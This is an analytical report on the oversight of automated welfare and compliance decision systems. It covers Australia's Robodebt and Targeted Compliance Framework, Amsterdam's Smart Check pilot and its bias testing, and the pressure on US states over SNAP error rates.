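Courts and ombudsmen usually get involved after a system has run for months or years, so the agency using it has to find most of its own errors. Even large agencies with plenty of lawyers and programmers can fail at this, as happened in Australia more recently than Robodebt.

Australians on unemployment benefits have to apply for jobs and attend appointments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, people who repeatedly fail to meet these obligations without a good reason can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have their payments cancelled for four weeks. Software runs most of the framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia makes the payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the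 two agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

### Legal authority, before building and after every change

Robodebt started without the legislation that government lawyers had said it needed. The compliance framework had a legal basis at first but later lost it. Until April 2022, the law said an official "must" penalise anyone who had persistently failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. Nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically.

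DEWR's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that it did not intend to change any process, and Services Australia seems to have raised no further concerns.

An agency needs a written opinion from a lawyer who has seen how the software works on whether the law permits the decision and permits a computer to make it. It needs a new opinion whenever the law or the software changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 guide suggests linking each rule in the software to the section of the act behind it, so that staff can find the affected rules when a section is amended. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) wanted budget proposals to state whether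 the Australian Government Solicitor had reviewed and agreed with any legal advice, which makes it harder for a department to rely only on advice it likes.

An outsider can test this capacity by picking the automated step that takes the most money from people and asking which section of the law authorises it and when a lawyer last advised on it. If the advice predates that section's latest amendment, the agency doesn't know whether the step is lawful.

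### Validation on its own data

Salta's ministry relied on a developer's faulty test. An agency needs people independent of the developer who can test the system on the agency's own recent cases, because results from another county or country come from different records and a different population.

For a rule-based system, the guide recommends "known outcome" tests. Staff write fictional cases, work out the correct answers from the law, and check whether the software gives the same answers. One case of someone who worked for half the year and claimed a benefit for the other half would have exposed the error in income averaging before the first letter went out. A risk score has no correct answer to look up, so the agency has to compare the score with what later happened to real people.

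The agency must repeat the tests after each change, including repairs. DEWR's IT staff found an error in April 2020 that kept people in the framework's penalty stage for too long, and later found a second, similar one. The two errors affected 1,165 people. The fix DEWR released in August and September 2023 caused a third error, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people.

Once a system is running, the agency should regularly check a random sample of its decisions. A small sample may contain no errors even when the system makes many. If 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore cannot rule out an error rate of about 1%, which is 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. As a rough rule, after n checks with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, so an agency that wants to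 rule out a rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000 error-free checks.

A random sample can also miss a fault that always hurts the same small group. If 2,000 of a million applicants have a rare disease and the system is wrong about all of them, a random sample of 300 applicants has a 55% chance of including none of them. The agency should therefore draw separate samples from the groups the system is most likely to get wrong.

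Checking a sample of decisions finds only the errors that the checkers recognise. Services Australia had a quality team that checked whether decisions followed the law, but the agency believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so the team would probably have passed all 964 cases. At least some of the checkers should work from the statute instead of the agency's manual.

When an agency announces a low error rate, the useful follow-up questions are how many decisions it checked, how it chose them and who checked them.

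### Access to the model under contract

Chile's ministry depended on outside firms to run its model, and its contracts did not provide for anyone to check the predictions. Contracting out a system can also keep it secret from the public. Miller's *A New 'Machinery of Government'* describes a social housing tenant in New South Wales who asked how the state calculates rent subsidies. An outside company had written the software, and a tribunal ruled that the department did not hold the source code and algorithms the tenant wanted, so it did not have to release them.

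Miller, the state's Ombudsman, argues that a contract must at least allow an agency to give the source code and data to a court, an ombudsman or another review body. This is a low minimum, because an agency that waits for an investigation before looking at its own model will find errors late. The agency needs a copy of the software, including earlier versions, the documents on how the developers trained and tested it, and the right to hire somebody else to examine all of this. The best time to get these terms is before signing, while the supplier still wants the contract.

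A simple test is to ask the agency to rerun one of last year's decisions without the supplier's help, using the version of the system that was in use at the time.

### Enough time for reviewers, and an override

If an agency flags 20,000 cases a week, roughly the rate at which Robodebt sent notices in late 2016, and an official spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take 5,000 hours a week. At 35 hours a week each, that requires about 143 full-time reviewers, or 179 if leave, training and meetings take up a fifth of their time. Cutting each review to two minutes would reduce the 143 to about 19.

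An agency that employs 19 people for this work can therefore spend only two minutes on each review, regardless of its policy. That is enough time to check a name and click "approve", but even 15 minutes may be too short to phone an employer about old payslips.

If each reviewer costs A$100,000 a year, 143 reviewers cost A$14.3 million a year and 19 cost A$1.9 million. The A$14.3 million is about 5% of the A$300 million a year that Robodebt's first budget package was supposed to save. The budget would have lost more from the debts that competent reviewers rejected. Miller warns that agencies exaggerate the savings from automation when they compare the wages a tool replaces with only the cost of building and running it, leaving out testing, maintenance and training.

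If the agency can't afford 143 reviewers, it can flag fewer cases. Thirty reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each case can review 4,200 a week, so the agency should set the system to flag no more than that.

Australia's Federal Court has used similar arithmetic. Miller reports that it overturned some immigration decisions because the official had too little time to read the papers between receiving them and deciding. Anyone can apply the same test to an agency by dividing its reviewers' working hours by the number of cases they close.

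Reviewers also need to be able to override a result, which Australia's aged care assessors cannot do, and to see the documents behind it. An outsider should ask how many results reviewers replaced last month and why. If they replaced none, they probably aren't really reviewing the results.

### Appeals and complaints as an early warning

The departments of Human Services and Social Services learned little from the Robodebt cases they lost. A Royal Commission found that neither had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials' attention, as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). The Ombudsman examined four agencies, including Services Australia, and found that they could still do much more to learn from tribunal decisions. Some treated tribunal cases as a matter for in-house lawyers, and agencies often sent the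 tribunal the documents without appearing at the hearing.

The Ombudsman recommends that senior executives receive quarterly figures on how many decisions the tribunal overturned and how many cases were settled or withdrawn. Settlements matter because agencies tend to settle the cases they expect to lose. Services Australia has since promised, in its *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review*, a legal review of every decision that the tribunal changes. This is an improvement, though it may leave out cases that the agency settles before the tribunal rules.

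Executives can read a quarterly report and do nothing, so an agency should also decide in advance which results will require it to stop using the system.

Every month, the agency counts the complaints, internal reviews and tribunal cases it resolved, and how many changed the original decision. Dropping or settling a debt counts as changing the decision. The agency counts withdrawn cases separately, because including them can hide a problem, as the aged care figures showed.

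The agency breaks down the figures by group, such as age, disability, language, region and type of work, and by software version. It also records the cause of each change, which might be wrong data, a wrong calculation, a wrong reading of the law or new evidence. If the agency could have obtained the new evidence before it acted, it should record the change as its own error. Under Robodebt, for example, if a recipient found old payslips and the department cancelled the debt, an official could have recorded "new evidence" and concluded that the system had worked.

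Suppose that reviewers changed 20% of challenged decisions before automation, and that the agency has resolved 50 challenges from casual workers this month. At the earlier rate, it should expect reviewers to have changed about 10 of those decisions. Chance alone would produce 19 or more changes about once in 400 months, so 19 is a reasonable trigger for a pause. An agency that tracks 40 groups makes 480 such comparisons a year and should expect about one false alarm a year, which seems tolerable.

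The old rate may itself be too high. According to student visa figures in a submission on the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Inquiry into the Administrative Review Tribunal and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* page, the tribunal set aside 47% of decisions and affirmed only 22%. Compared with that baseline, an equally bad month would look normal. The rule therefore also needs a fixed limit, for example that the agency pauses if it changes more than a third of challenged decisions for three months in a row.

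The threshold for pausing should be much lower for an error of law. If a tribunal rules that the method is unlawful, or a lawyer advises that it is, even in a draft, one case is enough, because the same reasoning applies to everyone. The agency should pause and then either accept the ruling or appeal against it. In August 2024 a tribunal decision cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating some older debts. Two months later the department announced it would go ahead on its own interpretation of the law. If the tribunal is wrong, a quick appeal will settle the matter and the pause will be short.

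The pause should start automatically once the figures reach the threshold. It should stop only new debts, penalties or refusals of the kind in question, while payments continue. Restarting should require a written decision from a named official who is outside the programme and has no savings target to meet, such as the chief counsel. A minister could overrule that official, but only in writing.

### How selective appealing distorts the warning

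The rule counts only successful challenges, so a campaign of baseless complaints cannot trigger it. A harder problem is that people who challenge a decision differ from those who don't.

Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions about fluent English speakers, of which 200 are wrong, and 10,000 about people who speak little English, of which 600 are wrong. One in five of the wronged English speakers appeals, compared with one in fifty in the other group, and every appeal succeeds. That changes 40 decisions for the English speakers and 12 for the other group. The system's error rate is three times as high for people who speak little English, but an agency that looked only at successful appeals might conclude that the system treats fluent English speakers more than three times as badly.

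Many people also cannot know that they have grounds for an appeal. Commenting on another unlawful practice, Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson said people cannot make an informed choice about seeking a review if they don't know an agency is misapplying the law, Magnetic Community News reported.

Publicity distorts the figures in the other direction. After a critical news story, many people whose decisions were correct may also appeal, so the share of successful appeals falls even though the system has not improved. The agency should also track how many of every 1,000 decisions it makes are later changed.

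Tribunal cases are also slow, with a median of 16 weeks for those against Services Australia in 2023–24. An agency sending 20,000 notices a week would send 320,000 before the tribunal resolved a typical case lodged on the first day. Complaints and internal reviews give earlier warning. The agency should also watch for a rise in unanswered letters, since people who never reply may be in the most trouble.

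For these reasons, appeals can reveal a fault but cannot show that a system is safe. To show that, the agency needs the random sample, which includes people who never complained.

### A suspension power that someone will use

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter warned it that its automatic cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost 10 months after the warning, but did not announce this publicly. DEWR did not pause automatic cancellations under a different section of the act until late September, and another 45 people lost their payments under that section in the meantime. It first briefed the Ombudsman's office in November.

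The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused at the first warning, but thought it certainly knew enough to do so once it had the draft advice. By waiting, DEWR appeared to have shifted the risk of being wrong onto job seekers.

Taking that risk would have cost DEWR little. At 2025 rates, four weeks of the main unemployment payment came to between A$1,430 and A$1,673 for most people, depending on their household. Even if DEWR had cancelled none of the 964 payments, it would have spent at most about A$1.6 million more. The penalties are meant to make people look for work, which was some reason to continue, but a few months without the harshest one would have made little difference. Robodebt's promised savings help explain why ministers kept it going, but DEWR had far less money at stake. More likely, its officials required more certainty to stop the system than to keep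 it running.

Suspension power is the authority of a named official or body to stop a system while somebody investigates it. DEWR's secretary had that authority but no deadline for using it. An agency should set a deadline, perhaps five working days after a written warning that the system may be unlawful, and require written reasons for continuing to use it. The agency also needs a way to work without the software. The guide recommends that agencies be able to turn off parts of a system and have trained officers who can decide cases by hand. An agency that has dismissed everyone who knew the manual process may be unable to stop using the system.

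An outsider should ask who can stop the system today and when somebody last did so, even in a drill. If there has been a real warning, the best evidence is how many days the agency took to pause the system after receiving it.

### Records good enough to find and repay everyone

The Dutch benefits office could not reconstruct its selections, and the compensation programme at first missed thousands of victims. To repair an error, an agency must know whom the error affected, how much each person lost and where they live now. For every decision, it should save the data it used, the version of the rules, the name of any official involved and the letters it sent. The guide adds that users must not be able to alter this record, and that the system should be able to run old versions of its rules so that staff can recalculate past decisions.

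Even a complete computer log can omit important facts about a person. Private contractors deal with most of the job seekers in Australia's compliance framework. According to ACOSS (2025), a national body for welfare charities that had complained to the Ombudsman, a second Ombudsman report found that these contractors were not properly recording people's full circumstances, which led to wrongful suspensions and cancellations. DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025). The Robodebt inquiry found a related weakness at Services Australia and recommended that file markers showing someone is vulnerable never expire automatically.

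Before it launches the system, the agency also needs a plan for repaying people. Cancelling a whole class of decisions at once is much faster than reopening each file. The inquiry wanted Services Australia to stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, where the law allows, which leaves less to repay. Where the agency has bank details, it should send refunds without waiting for applications, because people who missed the original letter may miss the next one too. Agencies often handle repayment poorly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Financial Remedies for Government wrongs* found that the agencies it examined failed to decide compensation claims promptly and consistently or to learn from them.

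An outsider can test the agency's records by choosing one rule and one past month, then asking how many people the rule affected that month and how much they lost in total. An agency with good records can answer within a week.

### What the Ombudsman's guide leaves open

The guide covers most of this list, but it is weakest where an agency would have to commit to a specific number, name or deadline.

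| Capacity | What the 2025 guide asks for | Can a small agency share or buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A legal basis for the decision and for automating it | It can buy advice, but its own staff must explain the process to the lawyer |
| Validation | Tests before launch and after each change, mainly of written rules | It can share a testing team, but needs some local cases |
| Access to the model | Assurance from contractors that they have followed the law and good practice | It can share standard contract terms |
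| Reviewers | Training and a reminder that the judgement is theirs, but no minimum time | Only if the reviewers know the local service |
| Appeals as a warning | Routes for review and use of complaints data, but no threshold for a pause | It can share analysts, but must read its own complaints |
| Suspension power | The ability to turn off parts of the system, but no named person or deadline | No |
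| Records | A secure audit trail, old versions of the rules and a repayment plan | It can buy software, but its own staff must write good case notes |

The guide's checklist is optional, and the first edition, published in 2007, did not prevent Robodebt, whose pilot began eight years later. In 2022, Parliament did require DEWR's secretary to issue binding protections for people in automated employment services. More than three years later there were none, because the secretary was waiting for the government's general framework for automated decisions.

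### Do agencies have the people?

In the compliance framework, the agencies had lawyers, programmers and quality teams, but no one was responsible for making sure the lawyers knew what the software did. Hiring more people would not have fixed that, but putting a lawyer, a programmer and a caseworker in one room might have. The Robodebt inquiry also recommended that senior executives spend some time in front-line jobs, which costs very little.

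People who can audit a statistical model are scarce. Miller thinks ombudsman offices probably lack the technical staff to do it. Pay probably makes the shortage worse, since people with these skills can usually earn more at private firms. An agency may do better to hire one well-paid person who can tell when an outside expert is wrong than several lower-paid staff who can't.

Reviewers are easier to find, but they are a permanent cost. The Point (2026) reported that after the second Ombudsman report, the Australian government set aside A$44 million for the compliance framework, largely for human decision-makers who will consider people's individual circumstances. An agency should budget for reviewers before it automates the work.

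### What small agencies can share

A town with three child protection workers cannot employ a statistician. It can join other towns in paying for a shared team that tests models and negotiates with suppliers, or a national agency can provide one. The team should not work for the company that sells the model.

Sharing also helps small towns because they have too few cases to measure how well a tool works, however much they spend. Suppose ten children in a town come to serious harm in a year, and the tool had flagged eight of them. The true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the town learns very little from its own data. Twenty similar towns would get a useful estimate by pooling their data. But a pooled figure can hide one town where the tool fails, for instance because the local hospital records injuries differently, so somebody in each town still has to read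 some of its own cases.

The power to stop a system is the hardest capacity for an agency to hand over to a shared team. The team can recommend a pause, but it may be slow to learn of a local problem and doesn't answer to the families involved. The agency also needs enough local staff to do the work by hand during a pause. If nobody at the agency has the authority and confidence to switch the system off, the agency should not use it to take away people's money or investigate their families. It could still use software for low-risk work such as filling in forms or renewing a benefit.

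## Would better oversight have prevented these failures?

Skilled staff and good records help only if an agency that finds an error is willing to fix it. Australian officials knew before Robodebt began that the method needed new legislation, and Dutch officials could see that the repayment rule was taking a whole year's benefit from families over small mistakes. More lawyers and testers might only have produced more warnings for ministers to ignore, because governments wanted to save money or look tough on fraud. On this view, the worst cases were failures of policy, and adding oversight capacity is the wrong remedy.

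Thompson (2024), in *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, reports that a benefits scam in 2013 cost the Dutch government about €4 million, and that lawmakers then put tax officials under intense pressure to crack down. By the end of 2025, the government had spent €6.9 billion on repairing the damage, more than 1,700 times what the scam had cost.

The pressure behind Robodebt came from the budget. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Terry Carney, the law professor who ruled against averaging in 2017, draws on research by Jacob Priergaard to explain how it worked. Cabinet's budget committee expected departments to find savings. Human Services could not change welfare policy, which belonged to Social Services, so it could save money only by running its services more cheaply or recovering more from claimants. Robodebt was meant to do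 both. Priergaard argues that the Royal Commission's recommendations left this pressure in place.

A government can leave a fault in place even when it is well known. Under Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, payments swing widely for some people with irregular earnings. Carney describes how the government refused to change this after adverse findings and successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

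### Would stronger duties have made the warnings harder to ignore?

Robodebt's warnings were easy to ignore because most were private, in draft legal advice or unpublished tribunal rulings. If the budget rules had required officials to attach the legal advice, they could have hidden it only by withholding or falsifying a document that ministers were expecting. Officials risk very little by ignoring an email, but if they have to sign written reasons for continuing, they leave evidence for a later inquiry. A power to suspend the system helps more if it belongs to someone who doesn't need the savings.

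A new reporting duty in Australia has had mixed early results. The president of the new Administrative Review Tribunal can refer a problem that affects many people to ministers, department heads or an advisory council. The department then has three months to report what it has done. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned the department's handling of income apportionment. The tribunal acted quickly, but in March 2025 the council declined to hold an inquiry. Carney points out that nothing guarantees that a department will meet the deadline or fix the problem.

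A government with a majority can also change the law to suit its system, as Australia's did when it retrospectively validated apportionment. But it has to do so in parliament, where opponents and journalists can see it, which is still an improvement over a decision that nobody outside two departments knew about.

Such duties help less when the harsh treatment is legal. Carney doubts that the accountability system of the time would have ended an otherwise identical but legal Robodebt without a change of government. The Dutch repayment rule came close to this. It came partly from legislation and the courts upheld it for years, so an official with the power to suspend unlawful systems would have had little ground to suspend it. In Salta, by contrast, one competent tester at the ministry could have found the fault before the governor went on television. Better oversight would probably have prevented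 Salta's failure and shortened Robodebt, but it would have done much less about the Dutch rule.

### What Amsterdam built

Amsterdam prepared far more carefully than any of these agencies. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select social assistance applications for closer review. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports presents an investigation of the project that it carried out with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and documents as soon as they asked. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent back the totals.

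Normally, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

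Amsterdam's model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports a cut-off score of 0.56. If an application scored above that, one official checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register.

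The prediction target, "investigation-worthy", was weaker than the rest of the design. It was a judgement by the city's own staff, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### How the city tested for bias

Testing a model for fairness requires choosing what to equalise between groups. Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the city's first model.

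| What to compare | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. The last row suggests the reverse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. These results come from the same model and the same people. They conflict because the groups had different recorded rates of trouble. The table's figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When the rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot make all four rows equal. (The recorded rates may themselves be biased,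 since they depend on what officials decided.)

The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a reasonable choice, though another city could justify equalising a different row.

The developers then ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

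To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This weakened any link the model had learned between features associated with nationality and the need for investigation. Afterwards, the two groups were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the developers corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and a bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked for, grew. In the city's internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

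### What the clients' council advised

Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The developers presented the project in late 2021 and answered questions, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

According to an account of the project from the city's side on openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It also objected to the lack of democratic control and to processing so much personal data to catch so few people. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, which seems about right, since the old process flagged around 7% of people and fewer than half of the investigations found anything.

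The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the project. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. The elected city council first heard of it in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are hard to detect because each extra division leaves fewer people in each group.

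### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources disagree about the exact months. The model flagged more people than the old process did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The biases had also reversed since the first test, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

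The system produced extra flags because more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigating, but very few new applications did. Suppose a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case needs investigating when half of all cases do, which is odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 4% of new applications need investigating, there are 24 that don't for each one that does, so the odds fall to about 1 to 19 and the same score means a 5% chance. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

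The reversed biases are harder to explain, but part of the change may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or about 22% more women than men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many, to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

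The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version of the accuracy results fits better with what the city did next, but neither version is based on a good comparison. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications, whereas MIT Technology Review's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone would have given the city a clear answer about accuracy, though not necessarily about every kind of bias.

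In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for about 12 more months, which would have supplied roughly the number of applications needed. The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Was this a failure or oversight working?

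Smart Check failed as a tool for selecting applications, but the oversight mostly worked. Amsterdam had set conditions in advance, tested them, and stopped within months when it could not meet them, whereas the national childcare benefits model ran for more than six years. Amsterdam's pilot still did harm, because people it wrongly flagged were investigated. The Participation Council had also told the city to stop 20 months earlier, partly because it feared discrimination.

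Smart Check is a weak test of the claim that politics overrides what officials know, because the political incentives in Amsterdam favoured stopping it. The expected savings were small, and the childcare scandal had just shown how much a biased model could damage a government. Groot Wassink told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised a pilot with "enormous bias". The case shows that testing can stop a bad system when the politician in charge is willing to hear the result, but it is little evidence of what would happen under a minister who has already promised a billion dollars in savings.

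Stopping the project also returned the work to caseworkers the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

The city's public records also have flaws. The city edited the Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, and the entry correctly lists the system as out of use. But it still includes the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do, and it omits the reason the project ended.

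Other Dutch cities did less. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found in *gekleurde technologie* that responsibility for the model was badly organised and that the city had done too little to prevent bias, for example from a proxy for low literacy. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) filed freedom of information requests with ten Dutch municipalities for all the impact assessments and bias analyses of their algorithms. Requiring an agency to assess a system does little for outsiders unless the agency also publishes the assessment.

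### Can prevention work for mass decisions?

Amsterdam was able to stop Smart Check before it affected many people. But Carney argues that most proposals for preventing harm before launch would not restrain a national government, because they underestimate its power to start a project and control what the public hears about it.

Carney accepts that this early stage deserves the most attention in theory, because an automated system can harm many people quickly. Public hearings before an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably give enough protection. But governments have never seriously considered them, partly because of the cost and delay. The usual alternative is co-design, in which the people who will use or be subject to a system help to design it. Carney thinks governments mostly use co-design to get approval for systems they have already decided to build.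 It protects people only if they can decide whether the system is needed, what form it takes and how it changes after launch.

The budget process also makes it harder to consult the public early. If a new system is supposed to save billions, the government will keep it secret until budget day. By then the savings are already counted in the budget, and the public can influence only the rollout. Carney therefore proposes that the government commit to starting with a trial that it can change in response to public feedback. The finance department would have to accept that this might greatly reduce the savings.

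The Amsterdam case supports much of this argument. Most members of the Participation Council did not want the project, but the council had no power to refuse the model. Consultation improved the project's details, and the council got age removed from the model.

Carney seems too pessimistic about trials, since a trial stopped Smart Check. Robodebt had a pilot too, but the department expanded the scheme even though its own officers were finding wrong debts. The difference was that Amsterdam had decided beforehand what would count as failure and had somebody in charge who was prepared to act on it. A law could require both before any system expands.

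Carney's preferred remedy is a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. The case for this is strong, because by Carney's calculation only about 400 of Robodebt's 794,000 wrong debts, or one in 2,000, ever reached an outside tribunal. Carney also thinks the regulator should not sort welfare systems into high and low risk. A regulator might have classed the apportionment errors as low risk because they were small in any one fortnight, but there were at least 100,000 of them and they built up over long periods.

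A regulator that acts only after launch may be too slow for a system that sends notices as fast as Robodebt did. The government that Carney considers too powerful to restrain would also have to create, fund and obey the regulator. The regulator would be more useful if a new system could affect only a few thousand people until the regulator had examined the results. This limit would work even if the government ignored warnings, provided that it needed the regulator's written consent to expand the system.

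### Should agencies score individuals at all?

Some people think agencies should keep improving and supervising these systems. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asks in MIT Technology Review's article why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. The best evidence for this view is that unaided officials are also biased and inconsistent, as Amsterdam found when it tested its own caseworkers. Children in the Colorado trial also seem to have been safer when social workers could see a score. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), published by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, gives qualified support. The commission it convened on Rotterdam's model concluded that a city may use risk profiles to select welfare recipients for re-examination, but only under strict conditions. Its members (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) included the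 ombudsman for the Amsterdam region and a Tilburg alderman.

Human bias is a good reason not to assume the old process is safe, but a weaker reason to use a model trained on that process's decisions. An agency can also reduce human bias directly, by checking random samples of decisions or hiding irrelevant details from the officials who make them. Chen observes that nobody in Amsterdam had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so.

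Others would restrict these systems to helping people. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to social assistance but had not applied. The Algorithm Audit commission would allow more variables if a re-examination were a service to recipients rather than a response to suspicion. Amsterdam already has some systems of this kind. Since July 2025, one has selected applications that qualify for relief from city taxes, and an official makes the final decision (Algorithm Register, *Discharge advice tool*). In another, creditors tell the city about a resident's debts and a counsellor tries to contact the resident within 14 days, according to the Algorithm Register. Even when defending algorithms in general, the city executive relied on examples such as parking checks and early help with debt rather than fraud scores (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

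This position is attractive because a wrong flag usually does the person little harm, but agencies can easily describe a system as "help". According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), Smart Check was meant to protect vulnerable people from debt by preventing overpayments that they would later have to return. The national childcare benefits model had a similar stated purpose. An agency should therefore group a system with the fraud scores, whatever its purpose, if officials can use its flags to stop a payment or open an investigation.

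Amnesty International, de Zwart and some welfare recipients go further and oppose any public use of AI to make such decisions about people's lives. Their best evidence is Amsterdam, which prepared well, followed nearly all the standard advice and still could not show that its model was fair. De Zwart also questions whether the state may judge people by a prediction drawn from past behaviour, and better testing cannot settle that question. Safeguards may not win over the people affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which the prospect of a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in such systems. An agency that depends on people to report their circumstances honestly has reason to care about this distrust, even though it does not show that the systems are inaccurate.

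For benefit fraud, the arguments against individual risk scores outweigh those in favor. An agency can check a random sample of claims, or compare specific records and ask about discrepancies, without ranking people by their resemblance to past offenders. These methods would probably miss some fraud that a good model would catch, but Smart Check did not clearly outperform caseworkers even after years of work.

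A complete ban is harder to defend in child protection. When somebody reports a concern about a child, a screener has to judge the danger with or without a score, and wrongly deciding to do nothing can leave the child with an abuser. The Colorado result gives agencies some reason to try a score when screening reports, under the same conditions as in that trial, but no reason to search the records of millions of families whom nobody had reported, as Chile did.

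## Where are AI agents entering welfare and child protection?

AI agents still seem to do very little of the work in welfare and child protection. Agencies more often use AI to answer caseworkers' questions, read applications or check them for mistakes. American states are moving especially fast because the federal government will soon charge them for errors in food benefits.

### Why American states are in a hurry

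The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps, helps roughly 36 million Americans buy groceries. States decide who qualifies, but the federal government has historically paid for all the benefits. Under a July 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* puts the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62% and cites an estimate that 35 states could have to pay.

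The penalties start on 1 October 2027 (Michigan House Oversight Subcommittee on State and Local Assistance Programs, *Michigan Food Stamps Report*, 2026). Michigan's SNAP payment error rate of 9.53% in fiscal 2024 could cost the state $300 million in fiscal 2028, and the rate has since risen (McClallen, *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, 2026). In October 2026 the federal government also cut its share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25% (Michigan Capitol Confidential, *Michigan's SNAP administration costs to jump $94 million*, 2026). States therefore have to make fewer mistakes with less federal money for staff, which makes software attractive.

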